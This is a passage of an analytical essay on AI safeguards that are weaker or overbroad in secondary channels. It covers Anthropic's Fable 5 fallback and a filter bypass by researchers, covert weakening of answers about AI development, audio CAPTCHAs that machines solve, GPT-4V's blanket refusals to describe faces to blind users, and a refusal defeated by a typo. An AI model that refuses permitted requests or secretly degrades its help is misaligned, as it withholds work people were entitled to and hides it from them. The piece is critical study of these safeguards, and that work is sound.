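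How much weaker Opus 4.8 is also depends on the task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) states that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

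Anthropic fairly cites these results as evidence that the bypass exposed no unique ability. The results also mean that the fallback would not have stopped someone who wanted only this kind of help. The fallback can withhold the most advanced skills, but the weaker model, Opus 4.8, can still do simpler hacking tasks, and its own safeguards have to deal with those.

Anthropic's published tests provide little evidence about the fallback model's answers. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters prevented any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but it ran those tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The results are good evidence that the filters detected the tasks, at least when nobody tried to disguise them. Testing the whole system would also require grading Opus 4.8's answers, especially in long sessions where it might continue work that Fable 5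 had begun.

### Harmless questions sent to the weaker model

The figure of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave at launch was an average over all subjects, so it doesn't show the large difference between users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology, the filters could have sent every one of them to Opus 4.8 and the average would still have been below 5%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Someone who asked Fable 5 to explain a blood test would usually have received an answer from the weaker model.

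Anthropic did this deliberately. It sets its filters to catch some requests that are very probably harmless, because a wider margin makes harmful ones less likely to get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. A broad filter is also easier to justify when a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

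After the Amazon researchers' report, Anthropic made the cybersecurity filter stricter. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic conceded that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic later relaxed the biology filter. Staff rewrote the rules behind it to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that this had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology should now mostly get Fable 5's own answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional drug researchers gained little. Anthropic offers some of them looser safeguards through a verification programme.

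The 85% reduction covers all biology-related fallbacks, not just the mistaken ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't report how many got through before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate filter and how much from a more lenient one.

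When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The 85% figure probably describes the August improvement, not a further reduction. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

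*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the fallback made it harder to compare models. Anthropic's own apps switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, but Claude Code, its coding tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. In other cases flagged requests were refused, so whether a question got an answer could depend on which entrance it came through.

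### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic had planned a different treatment for requests about building advanced AI systems, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated in the system card (quoted in Willison, 2026) that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It wanted to avoid speeding up developers who were breaking its terms by using Claude to build competing models.

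Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours of the launch. The critics included AI safety specialists who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

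That the policy affected only a small share of traffic was a poor defence of it. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question, ask for approved access or use another company's model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it or wrongly conclude from it that an idea does not work. Because nobody outside Anthropic could tell which answers it had weakened, even users whose requests it had left alone had reason to doubt their answers.

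Those doubts persisted into November 2026, when Pietro Schirano, a developer, complained that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage", according to Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training, such as work on kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips.

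A limit that Anthropic trains into a model applies in every app and API, so nobody can avoid it by switching channels. But it cannot trigger a notice, because no separate program decides when it applies. Anthropic also cannot lift it for an approved research group without giving the group a different model.

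## Audio CAPTCHAs: an accessible alternative that machines learned to solve

Websites had weakly protected alternative channels long before chatbots did. A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a test meant to distinguish people from programs, for example by asking a visitor to type the distorted letters in a picture. Sites use these tests to stop programs from opening fake accounts, posting spam or copying content in bulk.

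Blind people cannot pass a picture test, and a text description for screen readers would also give programs the answer. Many sites added a recording of spoken letters or digits, with distortion or background noise to defeat speech recognition. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of twenty years of these tests, describes a Yahoo version in which a child read out seven digits over the voices of other children. Passing either the picture or the audio test was enough, so a program could attempt whichever was easier.

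### Blind users' success rates

Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, tested ten types of audio CAPTCHA from major websites with 89 blind and 73 sighted people.

| Group and test | Solved at first try | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people, audio | 43% | 50.9 seconds |
| Sighted people, audio | 39% | 22.8 seconds |
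| Sighted people, pictures | Nearly 80% | 9.9 seconds |

The recordings were hard for everyone, but blind people took more than twice as long as sighted people to answer them, partly because sites had copied the layout from the picture test. A blind user had to start the recording and then move to the answer box with a screen reader, which talked over the digits.

Bigham and Cavender put the playback controls inside the answer box. Blind users' first-try success rose from 42.9% to 68.5%. The recordings stayed the same, so the change did not make the CAPTCHAs easier for programs to solve.

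In *Blind and Human*, Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020) tested four new audio CAPTCHAs with 67 visually impaired people. In one, participants added and subtracted spoken numbers, and in another they counted bird calls among other sounds. They solved all four faster and more accurately than a standard audio CAPTCHA. But the bird-call test was the easiest to pass by guessing, because the answer was always a small number.

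### Noisier recordings

Speech recognition kept improving while sites added more noise to their audio CAPTCHAs. *unCaptcha*, by Bock, Patel and Hughey, traces this history for reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, which Google bought in 2009. The last figure in the table comes from The Hacker News (2021).

| Version of the recording | Share solved by programs |
|---|---|
| Original, attacked in 2012 | Over 99% |
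| Digits instead of words, with background noise | 61% |
| Next update | 60% |
| 2017 version, up to ten digits with noise on each | 85% |
| Version in use in January 2021 | 97% |

Even the drop to 60% added little protection, since a program with that success rate needs an average of 1.7 attempts per pass instead of one. Bock and colleagues note that some researchers consider a test broken if programs pass 1% of the time, or even once in 10,000 attempts, because a large operation can keep trying.

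Repeated attempts take people much longer than they take programs. At the 2009 rates, a blind user would need about two minutes per pass, even if each new attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, and Bigham and Cavender found that second and third attempts rarely helped. The program in the 2017 test took 5.4 seconds per attempt, or a little over six seconds per pass.

In Marketplace's *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013), one blind user described listening to a recording about 30 times without ever passing. Bigham said in the same report that the clearer systems were probably also the easiest for programs to solve. None of these studies followed the same listeners through Google's updates, so it is unknown how much harder each added layer of noise made the test for them.

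Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested seven audio designs on five AI models and 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. Fanelle and colleagues designed the "calculation" and "counting" tests.

| Test | Solved by AI, lowest to highest result | Solved by people at first try |
|---|---|---|
| Geetest, clear digits | 93–100% | 100% |
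| Google, distorted speech with noise | 70–97% | 23% |
| MTCaptcha, digits over music | 10–47% | 80% |
| Telephone-quality speech with noise | 3–30% | 23% |
| Calculation | 0–63% | 80% |
| Counting a digit | 17–97% | 50% |
| Arkose Labs, classifying sounds | 3–47% | 77% |

The figures for people understate how often an individual listener passes, because three people tried each recording and the study counted only the one who needed the most attempts. If listeners succeed independently, a 23% chance that all three pass on the first attempt means that each has about a 62% chance, which is still below every AI result for Google's test. MTCaptcha and the Arkose Labs test did better, but programs still passed them far too often, and the models tested were older ones such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-Audio.

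Ding and colleagues propose another kind of recording, which reduces speech to a few whistling tones that people can understand after hearing the plain version. Every person tested passed on the first try, and the AI models failed all 300 attempts. The models' complete failure is odd because visitors choose from a small set of clips, so a program that guessed should sometimes be right. The researchers did not test a model trained on such sounds, which is what a determined attacker would use.

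### Withholding the recording

In 2014 Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA that assessed visitors before testing them. Many only had to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot", while those who seemed suspicious got a puzzle. According to Bock and colleagues, someone with no history of using Google's services got the hardest puzzle by default. They also cite a 2016 finding that a program could build up a convincing history in nine days, so a bot could face an easier test than a person who avoided Google for privacy.

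Google later began to refuse some visitors the recording. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) describes users who asked for audio and instead saw a message that their computer or network might be sending automated queries. The refusals may have stopped some programs, but a blind person who got the message had no other test to take.

A site could instead reserve the recording for people who register as disabled. W3C reports that disabled people and the organisations that serve them usually strongly oppose such schemes because of the stigma and the loss of privacy.

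### Checks without a puzzle

In late 2018 Google released a third version of reCAPTCHA, which scores each visitor and never shows a puzzle. Google acknowledges in its documentation that puzzles are not accessible to everyone and suggests the scored version to sites with accessibility requirements, as the accessibility company Pope Tech (2022) points out. A blind visitor with a good score can continue without having to solve a puzzle.

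The tick-box version intrudes on users' privacy. According to W3C, the data it collected included six months of Google cookies, the browser's plug-ins and every mouse click on the page. Such data might also reveal a disability, for example if someone never uses a mouse, and W3C notes that disabled people are generally reluctant to disclose their disability online.

Device-based checks can collect less personal data. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, proposed that visitors confirm they hold a security key or phone from a trusted manufacturer. If the device uses a fingerprint, the fingerprint only unlocks a key stored on the device, and the website never learns who the person is. People can choose a device that suits their disability. However, the check proves that someone has a device, which is weaker than proving that a person is present each time.

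None of these accounts gives comparable figures for how many people and how many programs pass the newer checks. The checks clearly improve access for people who never see a puzzle, but their effect on security is much less certain.

### Accessibility rules

According to W3C's 2021 note, a draft that its members have not endorsed, sites whose tests have no usable alternative "fail to properly recognize users with disabilities as human". The note also describes CAPTCHAs as increasingly ineffective and recommends considering other methods first. The New Zealand Government advises its web teams to avoid CAPTCHAs where possible.

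W3C's formal standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, is more permissive. It has long allowed a CAPTCHA if the page explains the CAPTCHA's purpose in text and offers a version that uses a different sense. An image CAPTCHA with an audio alternative can meet that rule even if most blind visitors fail the audio version.

Version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines added a rule on logging in. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that a site may not require people to remember, transcribe or solve something unless it offers another method or a way to help, such as letting a password manager fill in the answer. A recording that the user has to transcribe does not count as another method, so adding one to a distorted-text test is no longer enough.

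The rule has two large gaps. It covers logging in to an account but not opening one, when sites most need to stop fake accounts. It also allows tests that ask people to recognise objects, such as choosing every photograph that contains a car. A blind person still depends on the older rule for an alternative to those photographs. A stricter, higher-level rule removes the exception for object recognition.

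Jason White, an editor of the 2021 note, argued that the draft rule was best read as leaving the existing permission for CAPTCHAs unchanged. But under the current guidance, the rule applies to CAPTCHAs used for logging in.

### How well AI solves the picture tests

The audio recording is the weak point only if the picture test is stronger. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used an image-recognition model to solve Google's image grids 100% of the time, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. More complicated puzzles stayed difficult for machines for longer. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* reported that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles, which covered 20 types, and that every AI agent it tested did much worse.

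This had changed by February 2026. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved some puzzles every time and solved 80–90% of a harder type, in which the visitor swaps two squares to complete a row.

In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in June. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on uncluttered pages and 62% of the harder variants. The researchers also checked whether the clicks and drags were a plausible way to reach the answer. On the eight types that allowed this check, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

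That 45% is close to the rate at which blind people solved audio CAPTCHAs in 2009. At 45% per attempt, a program with three independent attempts would pass 83% of the time. Checking mouse movements may also wrongly reject people who have a tremor or who use a keyboard or switch instead of a mouse.

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle, and leading agents at first scored below 10% on them. According to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), the general-purpose model Seed-2.0-Pro solved 20.4% of them by September 2026, and the report's own models, which specialise in operating screens, did clearly better. The new puzzles depend on visual cues such as shadows and reflections, so a site that used them would again need an alternative for blind visitors.

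The audio version of Google's older tests is no longer clearly weaker than the image version. It is probably still weaker than the newest interactive puzzles, though no study cited here compares the same models on both.

### People who fail the newer checks

Adding noise to the recording made the test harder for blind people and stopped programs only briefly. Replacing the puzzle for everyone with a check that required neither sight nor hearing worked better, but many sites kept the old puzzles for visitors the new check could not classify.

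W3C reports that this happened to people who navigate by keyboard, as many users of screen readers do, and to people who browse privately or block cookies. Suppose, for illustration, that a site shows a puzzle to 2% of sighted visitors and 20% of blind ones. If the 2009 success rates still held, 0.4% of sighted visitors and 11.4% of blind ones would fail on the first try. When everyone had to take a test, the figures would have been 20% and 57%. Both groups would fail much less often than before, but blind visitors would go from failing about three times as often as sighted ones to almost 30 times as often.

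Device checks exclude a different group, since someone on a library computer or an old phone may have no device that the site trusts. Codes sent to a second device also exclude some people, because a deaf person cannot hear a voice call and someone without an accessible phone cannot read a text message.

One option is a single puzzle designed from the start for both blind and sighted people. *Towards A Universally Usable Human Interaction Proof* describes a test that pairs pictures with matching sounds. Both groups solved it more than 90% of the time, but blind users took 60 to 90 seconds. The test also used only 35 easily recognised sounds, which current models could probably identify.

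For visitors with an unclear score, Google advises sites to use measures such as two-factor authentication or review by a moderator. W3C suggests limiting what a new account can do, for example to three ticket searches a day. Such limits require no special device or browsing history, and they reduce the damage from programs that get through. They also suit a blind person who asks an AI agent to fill in a form. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would block that agent, because it is a program.

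## Describing faces to blind users: a safeguard that removed access

Like audio CAPTCHAs, a privacy safeguard from 2023 shut out blind people, in this case from an AI's descriptions of faces.

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who describe what the phone's camera shows. In March 2023 the company began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which sends a photograph to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the pilot started with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

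One early tester was Jonathan Mosen, the blind head of an employment agency in New Zealand. Deccan Herald's July 2023 article *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people’s faces* describes how he used the app to tell shampoo from shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Then the app stopped describing faces, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Mosen felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

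In September, David Redmond, a user who wrote about the episode that month, found that the app now rejected whole photographs if they contained a face, so people also lost descriptions of the clothes, the background and everything else in the picture. On 18 September Be My Eyes published a statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), stressing that users were asking for descriptions of faces, not names. The next morning it updated its privacy policy, and soon afterwards the app was describing faces again. Redmond asked the chief executive what had changed but got no explanation.

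A week later, Be My Eyes began offering the tool much more widely. Lane (2023), in *Exciting news! Be My Eyes is going live with Be My AI*, called the legal issues around faces the most notable of the testers' "ups and downs". OpenAI said in the system card, published the same day, that it was designing ways for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

### Four requests under one rule

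Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, gave several reasons for caution in the Deccan Herald article. The model could recognise mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, and it might mistake a slightly famous person for someone else. It might also make unwelcome comments about a person's gender or mood. According to the article, Illinois and Europe require companies to get consent before using biometric data such as a faceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a face.

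A ban on discussing faces deals with all these concerns, but it treats four very different requests alike:

| Request | Benefit to a blind user | Main risk | What a sighted person learns by looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a stranger | Knowing who is nearby | Stalking and loss of anonymity | Usually no name |
| Name a public figure | Following news and social media | A wrong name | Often the name |
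| Describe an expression or appearance | Checking one's own face, enjoying family photographs, following social cues | Mistaken or stereotyped judgements | The whole appearance |
| Recognise family or friends | Finding them in a room or a picture | Misuse of stored faceprints | The name |

Blind users' main argument is that they want what sighted people get by looking. This supports describing faces, recognising friends and often naming celebrities, but not naming strangers, which sighted people can't do by looking either.

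Naming strangers also raises the strongest privacy concerns. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's camera glasses with PimEyes, a face-search service, and identified strangers on the Boston subway, according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. GPT-4V was much less able to identify people. Agarwal said it recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the company's other staff.

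A wrong name was therefore the more likely harm, and a blind user would struggle to notice one. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), an interview study of 26 blind people, points out that people often need sight to understand what such software reports.

The risk of naming public figures depends on who they are. OpenAI asked in its system card whether models should identify Alan Turing from a picture. Turing died in 1954, so naming him seems unlikely to hurt anyone. Naming a private person who was briefly in the news is riskier. Google let well-known people opt out of its celebrity recognition, and OpenAI was considering the same approach.

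Descriptions of appearance range from observations to guesses. A smile is visible in a photograph and happiness can be inferred from it, but a person's job or personality usually can't be seen or inferred. Under its rules, GPT-4V refused to make such unsupported guesses, but it also refused to state age or race. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of people who use Be My AI, found that the app now conveys age, gender and ethnicity. Sighted people form an impression of these at a glance, though the software can be wrong and the person in the picture cannot correct it. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) warns that people who dislike being labelled this way may feel pushed into accepting face recognition so that the software will use their name instead.

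Describing a user's own face raises fewer privacy problems but can still hurt the user. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* quotes a man who felt insecure after a model's description of his hair colour and expressions differed from his own. Psychologists also worry that an AI's judgements of beauty could contribute to depression and anxiety. These risks are a good reason for an app not to volunteer ratings of attractiveness, but they don't justify withholding hair colour.

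### The same refusal, a different loss

OpenAI reported that in its tests GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone and 100% of requests for unsupported guesses. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model refused to give harmless descriptions, though it called the model's refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect".

Even measuring the over-refusal rate would have missed part of the problem. Suppose a blind user and a sighted user ask the same 100 harmless questions about photographs of people, and the model refuses the same 20 for both. The parity gap is zero, but the sighted user can answer most of the 20 by looking at the photographs, while the blind user has to find someone to ask or go without an answer.

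Blind users lose privacy when they have to ask another person for help. In research by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), one person valued Be My AI because it let blind people complete tasks "with more anonymity". If a rule meant to protect people in photographs stops an AI from describing faces, a blind user may have to show a private picture to a neighbour instead.

The person in the photograph still has an interest in privacy, whoever is asking. Redmond compares the conflict to a taxi driver objecting to a guide dog, where the passenger's right to travel with the dog takes priority. The comparison works fairly well for descriptions, which reveal only what other people present could see, but it is weaker for naming strangers. The driver knows about the dog and has to accept it only for the journey, while someone identified by a camera may never find out and cannot take the information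 back.

The wording of a refusal matters too. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to decline briefly, with replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and counted only short refusals as correct in style. A sighted user who gets this reply can see the face in the picture, but a blind user may not know that a passer-by caused the refusal, and so may not think to retake the photograph. The model could instead describe the rest of the scene and explain what it has left out, with little or no loss of privacy.

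### A blind father and a class photograph

Suppose a blind father receives a photograph of his daughter's class of 24 children. He asks an AI where she is in the picture, whether she is smiling and who is standing next to her.

Under a blanket refusal, a blind father trying to find his daughter in a school picture learns nothing, while a sighted father who gets the same refusal can still find his daughter within seconds by looking. The other 23 children gain hardly any privacy, because the school has already sent the picture to every family.

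An AI that may describe people but not identify them might mention a smiling girl with a long plait, third from the left in the second row, beside a boy in glasses. The father can find his daughter from this description if he knows that only she wore a plait that day, but not if five girls in the same uniform have plaits. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, adding an earlier portrait of her would not have helped, because GPT-4V also refused to judge whether two pictures showed the same person.

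The description may also get her location wrong. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly a third of an AI's answers about where something was in a picture were wholly or partly wrong.

Now suppose the AI can recognise people who have consented, or whose parents have consented for them. The father has enrolled his daughter, and another family has enrolled her best friend. The AI can tell the father that his daughter is smiling beside her friend and that there is a boy on her other side, but it cannot name the boy because his family has not enrolled him.

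But the software has to examine all 24 faces to find the two it knows, so it may create faceprints of 22 children whose parents never agreed. Doing this on the father's phone and deleting the unmatched faceprints immediately would remove most of the risk, though it might not satisfy every consent law. The software could also mistake another child for the daughter. If the chance of that is 1% for each of the other 23 children, the chance of at least one mistake is about 21%. The software should tell the father when more than one child seems to match.

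Who enrols a face also matters. Tilacum's *What GPT-4o Vision Actually Changed for Blind Users* describes how Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind people, recognises faces that the user has trained it on. This is convenient for a family album, but because the user decides who is recognisable, an abusive former partner could enrol someone who is trying to avoid them. Requiring consent from the person pictured gives better protection but makes more work for the blind user.

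The father should at least get a description of the class photograph. Recognition of consenting people is worth adding, because without it he may still not know which child is his.

### Refusals in daily use

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied how such limits work in practice. Between October and December 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people each spent two weeks using an app the researchers built on GPT-4o without adding any rules about faces. Participants submitted 551 diary entries and asked 549 questions that could be answered from their photographs.

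The model declined to answer 59 of these questions, including 28 about text and 15 about the identity of people or objects. It usually declined to describe people, but not always. One participant got several refusals to questions about gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance. Another participant got past a refusal because of a typing mistake. The model also refused to read some letters but read out one with details of a participant's salary.

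A limit that a typo can bypass does little to protect the people in photographs, but it still blocks users who ask clearly. The researchers conclude that developers' safety decisions can create artificial barriers to information that blind people might struggle to get privately any other way.

Wrong answers were more common than refusals. The model gave 122 answers that were wholly or partly false, including some about cooking instructions or doses of medicine. Fewer than 1% of entries sought a description of a person. That doesn't make face descriptions unimportant, since people may stop asking questions that an AI tends to refuse, and all the participants had already used similar apps. But even if a developer removed every unnecessary refusal, blind users would still get many wrong answers that they could not easily detect.

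Developers can set different limits for a product that serves blind people. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) prints a set of instructions adapted from Be My AI's system prompt. The instructions tell the model that it is assisting a blind person, permit it to describe adult content and require it to transcribe any text word for word on request, but they do not mention faces.

### Face recognition in smart glasses

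Camera glasses intensify the conflict because they can photograph people who never agreed to it. They also help blind people considerably. In December 2026, Don Overton, a blind Army veteran, told Congress that Meta's AI glasses help blind veterans live more independently (Hill, 2026, *Blind Army veteran tells Congress how AI glasses improve independence*). Meta has committed 130,000 pairs.

Meta has also worked on a feature called Name Tag, which would tell wearers who is in front of them. An internal document from May 2025, described in the Oman Observer article, proposed releasing it first to people at a conference for the blind and then to the public. The head of Be My Eyes called face-recognising glasses "so important and powerful" for blind people, and the president of the National Federation of the Blind said he would support offering them at its conference. EPIC (2026), a privacy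 organisation, urged the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to stop the plan.

In June 2026, WIRED found unreleased Name Tag code in the app that accompanies Meta's smart glasses. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology, but some core components had been in the app since January (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The app was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

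The following month Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company was still considering face recognition. He said that blind people's top request is to know who is in the room, and that they want to recognise people they know and are "not asking for a global central database of faces" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

That request justifies much less than Meta has considered. One option in the Oman Observer article was to identify strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Another was to recognise people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, which is closer to what blind users want. But someone who accepted a friend request years ago has not agreed to be identified by their face in the street.

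*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reports that Meta has also patented a system that would recognise people and assemble video highlights of the wearer's evening. The White Hatter's *Accessibility Shouldn’t Be a Shield for Poor Technology Design & Privacy Concerns* (2026) argues that benefits to blind people should not protect technology companies from scrutiny. The argument is sound here, because the patented use has no obvious connection with blindness and most of the more than 7 million people who bought the glasses in 2025 can presumably see.

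Bystanders also get little warning. Meta has pointed to a small light on the frame that shows when the wearer is recording. But the AI can analyse the surroundings through the camera without turning on the light, according to *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera* (Kimery, 2026). A blind bystander couldn't see the light anyway, so a safeguard that depends on it protects people unequally.

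OpenAI asked in 2023 whether blind people should receive special consideration in rules about faces. If a company named strangers only for blind users, it would have to check who is blind, and disabled people have strongly opposed having to register for easier CAPTCHAs. Recognizing only people who have consented requires no such check, because it is much safer no matter who wears the glasses. It could also help people with brain injuries, who Bosworth says often want to be reminded whom they are talking to and how they know them.

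## What the cases share, and ways to protect every channel equally

GPT-4V's refusal to describe faces worked as OpenAI intended, but it caused harm because it was so broad. In most of the other cases, a safeguard was weaker in a secondary channel than in the main one, or did not run there at all. In nearly all of them, an attacker can choose the weakest channel, while the people who depend on that channel cannot easily switch to a better one.

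The table compares the cases. Its figures for commercial filters come from *SEALGuard* (2025), which tested OpenAI's moderation service on unsafe prompts in English and Southeast Asian languages.

| Channel | Why it exists | What was weak | Best evidence | Who is harmed | What a repair can cost users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less-supported languages | People can use their own language | Safety training, sometimes comprehension | Aziz and colleagues: 87.9% of harmful requests refused in well-supported languages, 43.9% in the least-supported | Speakers who get unsafe answers, and targets of attackers who translate | More refusals of harmless requests |
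| Speech | People can use a chatbot without reading or typing | Response to what a voice reveals | Wang and colleagues: GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every request in a child's voice | Children, and people whose private answers others overhear | Refusals for adults who sound young or have slurred speech |
| Encoded text and invisible characters | Software can exchange data, and people can spell Persian or Sinhala correctly | Safety training and filters | Wei and colleagues: GPT-4's harmful answers rose from 3% to 34% in Base64 | Targets of attackers | Misspelled text, if a filter deletes characters |
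| Labels for screen readers | Blind people can use web pages | Separation of a page's text from the user's instructions | No measured failure rate | Anyone whose agent follows a planted instruction | Pages that an agent can no longer describe |
| Services that rely on a commercial filter | More people can use the service, and it keeps running during faults | Filter coverage | *SEALGuard*: detection fell from 59.7% to 29.4% outside English | Users of apps with no other filter | Slower answers, or none during an outage |
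| Older models | Existing software and research keep working | Outdated safety training | Begeek: Claude Opus 4.6 complied with ten of ten explicit requests | Teenagers who use apps built on it | Broken software, if the company withdraws the model |
| Fallback from Claude Fable 5 | People get an answer when a filter stops the first model | The weaker model's own safeguards | Anthropic: Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities | Targets of simpler attacks | Less capable answers |
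| Audio CAPTCHAs | Blind people can take the test | The test itself | Bock and colleagues: programs solved 85% in 2017 | Blind visitors, and sites that receive spam | Less privacy, or the need for a trusted device |
| Descriptions of faces | Blind people can learn what a photograph shows | Nothing, but the restriction was too broad | Redmond: the app rejected whole photographs that contained a face | Blind users | Nothing for users, though bystanders lose some privacy |

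A careless repair often burdens the same people whom the weak channel harmed.

### Four causes and their repairs

If a model lacks safety training for a channel, the model itself answers harmful requests there. The lasting fix is to train it on examples of both refusals and helpful answers from that channel. A filter can reduce the damage in the meantime.

If no filter covers a channel, the model may still refuse most harmful requests, but nothing catches its mistakes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard model, misses 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. More safety training for the chatbot would not change that difference. The developer has to train the filter on more Hindi, switch to another filter, or decide what should happen when no filter can check the text.

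Securing an outdated model usually takes no new research, because the company can put its current filter around the model, limit access to it or retire it.

If a company has deliberately restricted a channel too much, as OpenAI did with faces, more training or filtering would make the problem worse. The company has to narrow the rule, for example by permitting descriptions of people while still refusing to name strangers.

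Developers who test only the finished product can misjudge whether a safety failure comes from the model or its filters. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its July 2026 brief that nobody yet knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, their filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the product separately. Suppose a model without its filter gives unsafe answers to 30% of harmful prompts in Khmer, and the finished product to 28%. The filter is then stopping very few of the unsafe answers. If the product's rate were 3%, the filter would be stopping most of them, and the rate would return to 30% if the filter failed.

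### Converting everything to one form

Normalisation lets a developer reuse a filter that works well on typed English. The service transcribes speech, decodes unusual characters and translates other languages, then passes the result to the filter.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested this by comparing classifiers that read toxic comments in 17 languages with English classifiers that read translations. When no classifier had been trained on similar comments in the language, translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. When one had, translation did better in only three of seven. These comparisons used the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which a developer would not know in advance, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers kept the classifier fixed.

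These results measure how well a system ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, but not how many people a live filter would wrongly block. That number depends on how strict the developer makes the filter. Suppose, for example, that a service receives 10,000 requests in one language, and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Without translation | With translation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 60 | 85 |
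| Harmful requests missed | 40 | 15 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,900 | 99 (1%) | 396 (4%) |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 38% | 18% |

Translation catches 25 more harmful requests but blocks 297 more harmless ones, or about 12 for each extra harmful request caught. It is worthwhile only if letting one harmful request reach the model does more damage than turning away 12 harmless ones. That is clearly true of requests for help with a biological weapon, but probably not of requests for crude jokes.

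The trade-off gets worse as harmful requests become rarer. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, translation would block about 120 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it blocked. *HaloGuard 2.0* shows the same effect in a real test, where about one answer in six was unsafe. It wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the safe answers and missed about 7% of the unsafe ones. Because most answers were safe, these similar rates produced 1,482 false alarms but only 360 misses.

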